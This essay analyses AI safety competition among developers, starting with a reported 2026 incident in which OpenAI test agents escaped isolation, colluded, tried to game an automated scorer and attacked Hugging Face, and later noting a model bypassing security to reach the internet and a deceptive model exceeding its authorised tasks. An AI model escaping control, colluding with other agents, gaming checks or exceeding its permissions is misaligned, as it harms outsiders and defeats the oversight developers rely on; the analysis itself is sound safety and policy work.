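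In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the incident on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

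OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

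Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim in the attack was probably to learn how the scorer worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to gather information for the group. Much of this effort went into evading a check that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built.

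The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but a small part of the relevant activity was missing. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

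The incident is good evidence that one developer's failure can harm outsiders. Hugging Face neither built nor ran these agents, so it could not have prevented the attack by training its own AI more carefully. The incident also shows that safety techniques need to cover more than finished products, because the agents were taking part in an internal test and one of the models involved was for OpenAI's internal use. A developer could therefore adopt a technique for everything it sells and still not apply it to the internal models and tests where this kind of danger begins.

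The incident is much weaker evidence that one developer can endanger everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thought that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast comes from the head of a rival company who was arguing for slower AI development, and it depends on agents becoming more capable without better safeguards.

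### When most developers may be enough

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines a condition under which a few misaligned systems would not be fatal. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

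Christiano's version assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. This influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it. If an unaligned AI could profit by building factories or buying computing power, for example, people with aligned AI could do the same.

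If the assumption holds, careless developers would cause people to lose some of their influence over the future, but not all of it. Suppose people with aligned AI start with 90% of the world's resources and unaligned systems start with 10%. If both sides use equally good strategies, people should keep roughly 90% of the influence. Each additional developer that adopts a technique would still help, but people could keep most of their influence even if some developers never adopted it.

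Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in other arguments and listed ways it could fail. A large alignment tax would undermine it, because people would get less from the same resources. An unaligned AI might also care more about the distant future than people do, so it would save and invest while they spend. He thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the rest of the argument. In the comments, he added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Unaligned systems could then gain influence even after researchers knew how to align AI.

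Some strategies may be impossible to copy safely. A rogue AI that doesn't need food or clean air could threaten to release a disease or start a nuclear war, but people could not make the same threat without risking their own lives. Having nine times as many resources as the AI might not help them much.

Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, objected more generally that an AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans perfectly for its own ends. Unaligned systems could exploit those mistakes, and people might not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Dai therefore saw a tension between keeping an AI obedient and keeping it competitive.

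Christiano replied that people wouldn't have to choose the strategy. A user could tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, rather than telling it to start a car company. He said the AI would know as much as an unaligned system about which resources were worth having. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier descriptions of obedient AI used much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow requests to argue for safety and broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said the narrow examples described a step in training, not the AI people would eventually use. Other commenters still found his account confusing, and the exchange didn't settle whether an AI could be both fully obedient and fully competitive.

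Careful developers could also use AI to defend the world more directly. If they find and repair most software flaws, a rogue system has fewer to exploit. A rogue system may also struggle to earn money or gain allies when it competes with safe systems of similar ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" would probably be among the best defences against AI that others had built carelessly or used maliciously.

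Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since it implies that a careful company should keep building powerful AI. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If every careful developer stopped, careless ones would eventually have the most capable systems. People sometimes compare the situation to a race through a minefield in which any mine could kill all the runners. Running too fast is dangerous, but a runner who stops could still be killed by a mine that someone else steps on. Amodei doesn't think defence is enough on its own, and has also proposed outside evaluators and slower development.

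### How much capability careful developers need

A simple calculation connects the optimistic and pessimistic cases. Suppose it takes k units of defensive AI capability to contain one unit of rogue capability. Careful developers hold a share s of all capability, but lose a fraction t of theirs to the alignment tax. In the worst case, where everything the careless developers own goes rogue, the defence holds if

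s × (1 − t) ≥ k × (1 − s), or equivalently s ≥ k / (k + 1 − t).

The table gives the smallest share of capability that careful developers would need.

| Defence needed per unit of attack (k) | No tax | 10% tax | 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

If attack and defence are equally difficult and there is no alignment tax, careful developers need only half of all capability. If defence is nine times as difficult, they need 90%, so ten equally capable developers could tolerate one careless member. A 10% alignment tax would raise the required share to 91%, and all ten would then have to be careful. As defence becomes harder relative to attack, the required share approaches 100%, and every developer has to adopt the technique.

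Nobody knows the value of k, and it probably varies with the type of attack. It might be low for attacks on software that defenders have thoroughly checked and very high for a new disease that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Legal limits on defensive AI would raise it. A rogue system will choose the type of attack that is hardest to stop, so an average across all types would be misleading.

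A developer's share of capability also differs from its share of customers, because capability depends partly on computing power and on the quality of the models a company keeps for its own use. Open-weight models make shares harder to calculate, because no single developer controls how people use them. Timing matters too. If careful developers have 95% of capability this year but a careless rival has a much better model next year, their earlier lead will help only if they used it to strengthen the world's defences.

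The formula assumes that the careful developers work together and that their own AI is aligned. If half of them stay out of the defence to protect their profits, that half's capability doesn't count towards it. If the developers' alignment technique has a hidden flaw, some of the capability counted towards the defence may belong on the opposing side.

### A technique that fails everywhere

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who works with him at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers don't yet have an adequate technique to adopt. They expect that anyone who built a superintelligent AI with methods like today's would lose control of it. In their view, the 0.1% risk in the example of the ten developers is unrealistically low, and adopters would fail almost as surely as non-adopters. They think only a worldwide halt would work, and that every developer would have to take part,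 since a single project could cause the catastrophe. They therefore accept the strictest version of the weakest-link argument, but apply it to a ban instead of a training method.

A common argument for this kind of pessimism, similar to Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems, is that AI trained to reach many different goals learns to seek power because power helps with almost all of them. Amodei replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated than a machine with one fixed goal, and that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text.

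Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk. He expects AI systems to develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and thinks some of it could be persistent and destructive. His reply is a reasonable objection to the claim that disaster is inevitable, but it doesn't show that any current technique would control a superintelligent AI. If none would, the main obstacle is still inventing one that can, although wider adoption of current techniques could protect people from today's systems and perhaps give researchers more time.

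A technique might also seem to work for years before failing. Amodei notes that models can behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem that arises in training may not appear in tests. If every developer copied the same method, they could all discover the flaw at about the same time.

Current systems already misbehave in similar ways at different companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents make it risky to assume that ten developers' failures would be independent. They don't prove that one shared technique caused them, because the companies also train on similar data and give their agents similar tasks.

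Shared flaws can make it less likely that any developer fails but more likely that most fail together. Suppose again that each of ten developers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one developer fails, but only about a 1 in 360,000 chance that most of them do. If all ten rely on one method with a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of any failure falls to 5%, but every failure involves all ten, leaving no developer with an aligned system to contain the others.

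The same problem could arise when a developer uses one AI system to monitor another. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate found each other and cooperated, sometimes to their own disadvantage. They were not acting as monitors, so this is only indirect evidence, but a developer that uses a second copy of a model to supervise the first might get much less protection than it expects.

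Using several techniques would help only if the world could survive a partial failure. Suppose each of two methods independently has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw. If half of all developers used one and half used the other, rather than all using the same one, the chance that everyone fails would drop from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance that at least half of them fail would rise from 5% to almost 10%. Variety would therefore cut the risk of catastrophe by a factor of twenty if the remaining half could contain the damage, but would nearly double it if a single escaped system were enough to end human control.

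## What companies do when rivals take fewer precautions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on what they would do if competitors were less careful. OpenAI may relax some of its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. Anthropic promises certain precautions only while it is well ahead, or if its competitors are careful too. Both policies support the claim that competition discourages developers from taking precautions. But in 2026 both companies held back models they could have sold, which suggests that they will sometimes give up revenue for safety despite competition.

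### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a High capability could increase existing risks of severe harm, and a Critical capability could create new ones. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical.

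In April 2025, the company added a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
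- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In the full framework, OpenAI also promises to share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. Suppose 100 criminals want an AI's help with hacking, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95 of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 100 can use that one instead. OpenAI's safeguards still inconvenience honest customers but prevent hardly any crime, so relaxing them adds little to the overall risk. But a rival's misaligned system doesn't make OpenAI's any less likely to escape. The two risks roughly add up, as in the example of the ten developers, so OpenAI should find the third condition much harder to meet for misalignment.

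The fourth condition limits how far standards can fall. If two companies each promise to stay more protective than their least careful rival, neither can relax its standards until a third company has lower ones. Both could then drop to just above the third company's level, so a company that has promised nothing determines how low the others can go.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. A committee of its safety leaders judges whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient, and it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival might therefore make the committee more willing to approve a release, and OpenAI would not have to announce this as an adjustment.

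The clause is probably still in effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Constantin (2026) reported that by August, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company was rewriting it. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on September 1 that a model had reached that level in cybersecurity, still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement since, or to have used the clause.

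### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this stronger promise with two sets of measures, those Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors and those it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic doesn't promise to take the second set alone.

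Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most clearly from its own plans on AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a system be able to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use a stolen copy to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. Anthropic could complete all of these substantial measures and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

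Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

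Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, although the argument could still be correct.

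Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to be the latest. It keeps the structure of version 3.0. In a version between the two, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

### The three situations in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic promises to do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

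| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
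| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The two promises to delay don't apply to less capable models, however dangerous they are in other ways.

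The requirements to delay also don't apply when several companies reach this level at about the same time and at least one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. The field in late 2026 looks more like this than like either situation that would require a delay.

If Anthropic justified going ahead partly by pointing to the danger that other companies' models already posed, it would still have to publish a comparison with those companies, explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the comparison played a major part, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, would have to approve the decision. These rules make it harder to go ahead quietly, but they don't require Anthropic to stop.

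### When conditional promises can work

Conditional promises could help the five firms. In that example, the safety technique costs each firm 10, and each firm that skips it adds 4 to everyone's expected loss. Without promises, all five skip it and lose 20 each. If each firm instead promises to use the technique as long as the other four do, a firm that drops out reduces its loss from 10 to 4, but only until the others notice and drop out too, which raises its loss to 20.

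Whether a firm gains by breaking its promise depends on how quickly the others notice. Suppose these losses are monthly and the firms expect to compete for a year. A firm that breaks its promise saves 6 for every month before the others notice and loses an extra 10 for every month afterwards. If they take seven and a half months, it saves 45 and then loses 45, so it breaks even. If they would notice sooner, it does better to keep its promise. If they would never notice, it saves 72 over the year by breaking it. If the firms expect to compete for only six months, the others have to notice within about three and three-quarter months to keep a firm from profiting.

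Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic considered training runs much easier to conceal than missile silos and thought "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Anthropic therefore argued that a slowdown would be credible only if several leading laboratories, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another.

Firms can also make mistakes when they check whether rivals are taking precautions. If each of five careful firms has a 1% chance of wrongly appearing careless in any month, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them will do so within a year. If the others responded immediately by dropping the technique, a single mistake would end adoption everywhere. This is a good reason for OpenAI to require rigorous confirmation of a rival's lapse before it relaxes its own safeguards.

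A promise that depends on all five firms is useless if one of them never intends to adopt the technique. The other four would do better to make their promises depend only on one another, because each would lose 14 if they used the technique and 20 if they gave it up. Such an agreement could still benefit three firms, which would lose 18 each, but not two, which would lose 22 each. Anthropic's second promise to delay depends on every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. One careless competitor among them would therefore release Anthropic from it, even if the rest could benefit from staying careful together.

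Poor information about rivals affects the two companies' promises in opposite ways. OpenAI starts with its full requirements and may relax them only if it can show that a rival is careless, so when it can't tell, it must keep them. Anthropic starts with its own plans, and its rules on competitors require more only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the situations in those rules applies.

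### Retreat or candour

Many people saw version 3.0 as a retreat. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had ditched its defining safety promise. It quoted the original policy, which required the company to pause training temporarily if its models improved faster than it could comply with its safety procedures.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make the case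 for regulation to the US government.

Anthropic's commitments had therefore always been conditional in principle. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict requirements for future models and could lower them if its competitors were careless. It now starts with weaker requirements and will raise them if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund thought this made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments and other companies to act. They doubted that a report admitting to high risk while justifying a release would have the same effect. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if the underlying problem was collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning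 harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards, and it now promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund thought dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and relying on the exception. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

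Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted that its biggest change was giving up the implied promise to pause. He defended this change by arguing that even the existing safeguards had taken great effort, that the highest security standards were not yet possible, and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". He had also never considered a large voluntary pause a core goal of these policies.

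Karnofsky's argument is a good reason not to promise the impossible, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little beyond its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have committed to a minimum number of safety staff, or to getting its board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have kept either commitment fairly cheaply, whatever its competitors did.

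The rewrite is fairly direct evidence that competition discourages caution, because Anthropic wanted a reputation for safety and still cited its competitors as a reason to promise less. It is weaker evidence about what companies do, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

### Delays and restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

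Anthropic thus gave up about two months of wider sales. This probably cost it less than it would have cost a company struggling to keep up, because customers had few equally capable alternatives if the model was that far ahead. In the precipice model, too, a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. The decision therefore fits the view that competition discourages caution, though it contradicts the cruder claim that companies release whatever they can sell.

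OpenAI held back a model while facing closer competition. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

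The tests led OpenAI to give up a planned release in a close race. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers wouldn't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. And it was able to release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If fixing the problem had taken a year, or if customers would never have noticed the fault, the decision would have been a harder test of its willingness to fall behind.

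Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that both companies had also paused some training and releases and slowed others. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had introduced tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

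These measures can require a lot of computing power. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, far more than the roughly 1% estimated for Anthropic's newest classifiers. OpenAI accepted this overhead while several rivals had models of similar ability, so competition doesn't always prevent a company from accepting a fairly large alignment tax. However, it did so only after its agents had attacked another company, which gave it much more reason to fear for its reputation.

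In late November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work.

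Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Nothing in Appendix A clearly required the delay, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. A company may therefore be more careful than its written promises suggest, but outsiders can't rely on precautions it is free to drop.

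OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic slowed down after this leading rival did, so it is hard to know whether it would have done the same if OpenAI had continued at full speed. Lotz noted that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

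Amodei's proposals also suggest that the disadvantage of taking more precautions than rivals affected how much Anthropic was willing to do alone. He thought developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic would try waiting 14 days. A longer wait would put a company at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to wait too, so a firm in the same position as the five in the example might also choose a shorter wait when acting alone.

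Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported. But this is poor evidence that caution raises a company's value, because rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks.

### The race to the top

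Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. In a race to the top, developers copy each other's stronger safeguards to win staff, customers or trust. He wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asked them to mention that practice to the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, he claimed, those companies almost always became much more interested in it. He had sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

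Suppose one of the five firms saves 6 by skipping the safety technique but loses staff worth 7, who leave for firms that use it. The loss is greater than the saving, so the firm adopts the technique. Once all five have adopted it, none has an advantage in recruitment, but the technique can remain in use because any firm that dropped it would lose staff.

A safety practice helps a company recruit only if job candidates notice it and care enough about it to turn down other offers. Candidates could easily find out whether a company publishes its safety tests, but they would have much more trouble judging whether its monitoring can catch a model that hides its aims. A company might therefore compete for staff by copying the visible parts of a rival's safety work and neglecting the rest.

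Amodei didn't name the practices that rivals had adopted, or say how many recruits had influenced those companies. Companies may also have copied Anthropic because of incidents, new laws or their own research. His account plausibly describes how companies compete for scarce researchers, but it gives no way to estimate how much safer the industry has become as a result.

Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead gives a company more influence over others but "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic releases a better model, its rivals may copy its safeguards and also work faster to catch up. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

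Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but thought it "not entirely a good thing" that its models were so good. He wrote that Anthropic's approach looks great if the problems are difficult but the company can solve them, and grim if they are well beyond its abilities.

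This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. If other companies would have built equally capable models only a few months later, Anthropic has accelerated the field slightly, and even a modest improvement in those companies' safeguards might justify that. If Anthropic's success caused them to invest much more and move much faster, the same improvement might not be enough.

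### Lessons from image generators and aircraft

An older case seems to show a careful company losing ground. OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 with fairly strict safeguards and a waiting list. Stable Diffusion, which had fewer restrictions, was released for anyone to download that August. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in late September. Leike used DALL·E 2 as an example of a performance tax and noted that its less restricted rivals spread more widely.

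The order of events is consistent with competition having made OpenAI less cautious, but also with other explanations. The company had been admitting more users and improving its filters for months, so it might have opened the service at about the same time anyway. Stable Diffusion was also free, and programmers could modify it and build it into their own products, so it might have spread faster than DALL·E 2 even if both had had identical safeguards. DALL·E 2's safeguards were also meant to prevent misuse, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a technique that prevents misalignment but has a high alignment tax.

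Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) used interviews with experts to examine whether competition was making the aviation industry careless with AI. Hunt found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, so his findings are evidence against the idea that competition alone is enough to make companies neglect safety.

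However, aircraft makers can't sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it, and a rival that skips the tests can't sell one either. Crashes are also highly visible, and they kill the airlines' own customers. Developers of general-purpose AI have had much more freedom to decide when a product is safe enough, and a hidden flaw in a model might cause no obvious harm for years. Hunt's study therefore can't show that AI companies would be equally careful without similar rules.

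Even certification doesn't remove competitive pressure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US congressional investigation found that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to Boeing's failures, and that the regulator had delegated too much of its oversight to the company.

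## How safety techniques spread between developers

The argument's last premise is that safety techniques don't reach every developer automatically. After somebody publishes a technique, other developers have to learn about it, be able to implement it and choose to do so. They then have to apply it to every system that needs it, including those only their staff use, and keep applying it as new models replace old ones.

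### Five steps from a paper to protection

Suppose 100 models need a technique, and 90% of the remaining models get through each of these five steps. Only 59 end up protected, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. If only 30% get through the decision to use the technique, and 90% through each of the other steps, the number falls to 20. Ensuring that every developer knew about the technique would raise the number to 22, while doubling the share that choose to use it would raise it to 39.

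Frontier developers read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, so not knowing about a technique is probably a small obstacle for them. Implementing a technique can be harder, because a paper may leave out the training data and the engineering tricks that made it work. The alignment tax and competition affect whether a developer then chooses to use it.

A developer that adopts a technique may still not apply it everywhere, for example in internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping a technique also takes repeated work. The training that taught last year's model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't carry over to a new model trained from scratch.

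### How training on human feedback became standard

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's comparisons using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone having to write a definition of one.

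"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in June 2017, but the method took more than five years to become standard. OpenAI tried it on language models in 2019 and used it for InstructGPT in January 2022. Anthropic and DeepMind described chatbots they had trained this way later that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies could then see how many people wanted a model that followed instructions. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 in July 2023, and Alibaba had used it for its Qwen chat models by that September. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that doesn't need a separate model to predict people's preferences. DeepSeek was using it by January 2024.

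RLHF spread quickly once it had an obvious commercial benefit, as a technique with a negative alignment tax should. Its slow adoption before then is weaker evidence that developers were reluctant, because most language models were too limited to make useful assistants however well developers trained them.

Nearly all developers use RLHF, but that doesn't make their models equally safe. RLHF teaches a model to do whatever its raters reward, so a developer can use it to make a model more helpful while doing little about safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Huawei's comparison of 32 models, found large differences between companies. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and Huawei's own openPangu, all released in mid-2025, resisted harmful requests less well than a small Llama model Meta had released a year earlier. Newer models from Alibaba and Mistral, a French developer, did much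 better than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that the differences may reflect how much each company has invested in safety, although they had no data on spending.

### Classifiers against biological weapons

Classifiers are a better test of the premise, since few customers would pay extra for a filter that stops other people from making weapons. Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers in January 2025 and began using them on Claude Opus 4 that May, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with a similar safeguard, in which a fast classifier passes conversations about biology to a slower model that reasons about whether an answer would be dangerous.

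By November 2025, three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't exclude this danger, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review. Elon Musk's company xAI had adopted a more limited version. Its Grok 4 model had narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons but relied on written instructions to the model for radiological and nuclear ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Users can often persuade a model to disregard its instructions, whereas a separate filter works independently of the model.

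It is hard to know how much of this was copying. OpenAI had studied biological risks for years and might have arrived at the same design without Anthropic's paper. There is also no common public test of all these filters, so two companies that both use classifiers may offer very different protection.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some other companies had introduced classifiers but others hadn't, and that nothing required any company to keep using them. He worried that companies would drop them to save money, as in the example of the five firms. Dropping them now saves much less than it did in early 2025, which should help, but a company that never expected to use classifiers has little reason to follow the research that made them cheaper.

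### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* update.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these documents typically include plans for testing models during training and before and after release, and for overseeing and revising the policy. They also differ in important ways. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Canadian developer Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophes. xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely much more than most on numerical benchmark scores.

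A safety framework is a plan for using safety techniques, so a company can publish one without making any model safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises xAI for having no procedure that connects the danger thresholds in its framework to its decisions about releasing models. If this criticism is right, xAI has published a framework without the part that would change its behaviour.

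Companies can also adopt a strict framework and later relax it. The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented these findings as evidence that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. Over the same period, the companies published longer and more detailed frameworks, partly because legal deadlines were approaching, but made fewer firm commitments to stop.

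### What the surveys of adoption count

No survey measures the share of powerful AI systems that use a given safety technique. Existing surveys count documents, grade companies or test models, and each method can give a different impression of adoption.

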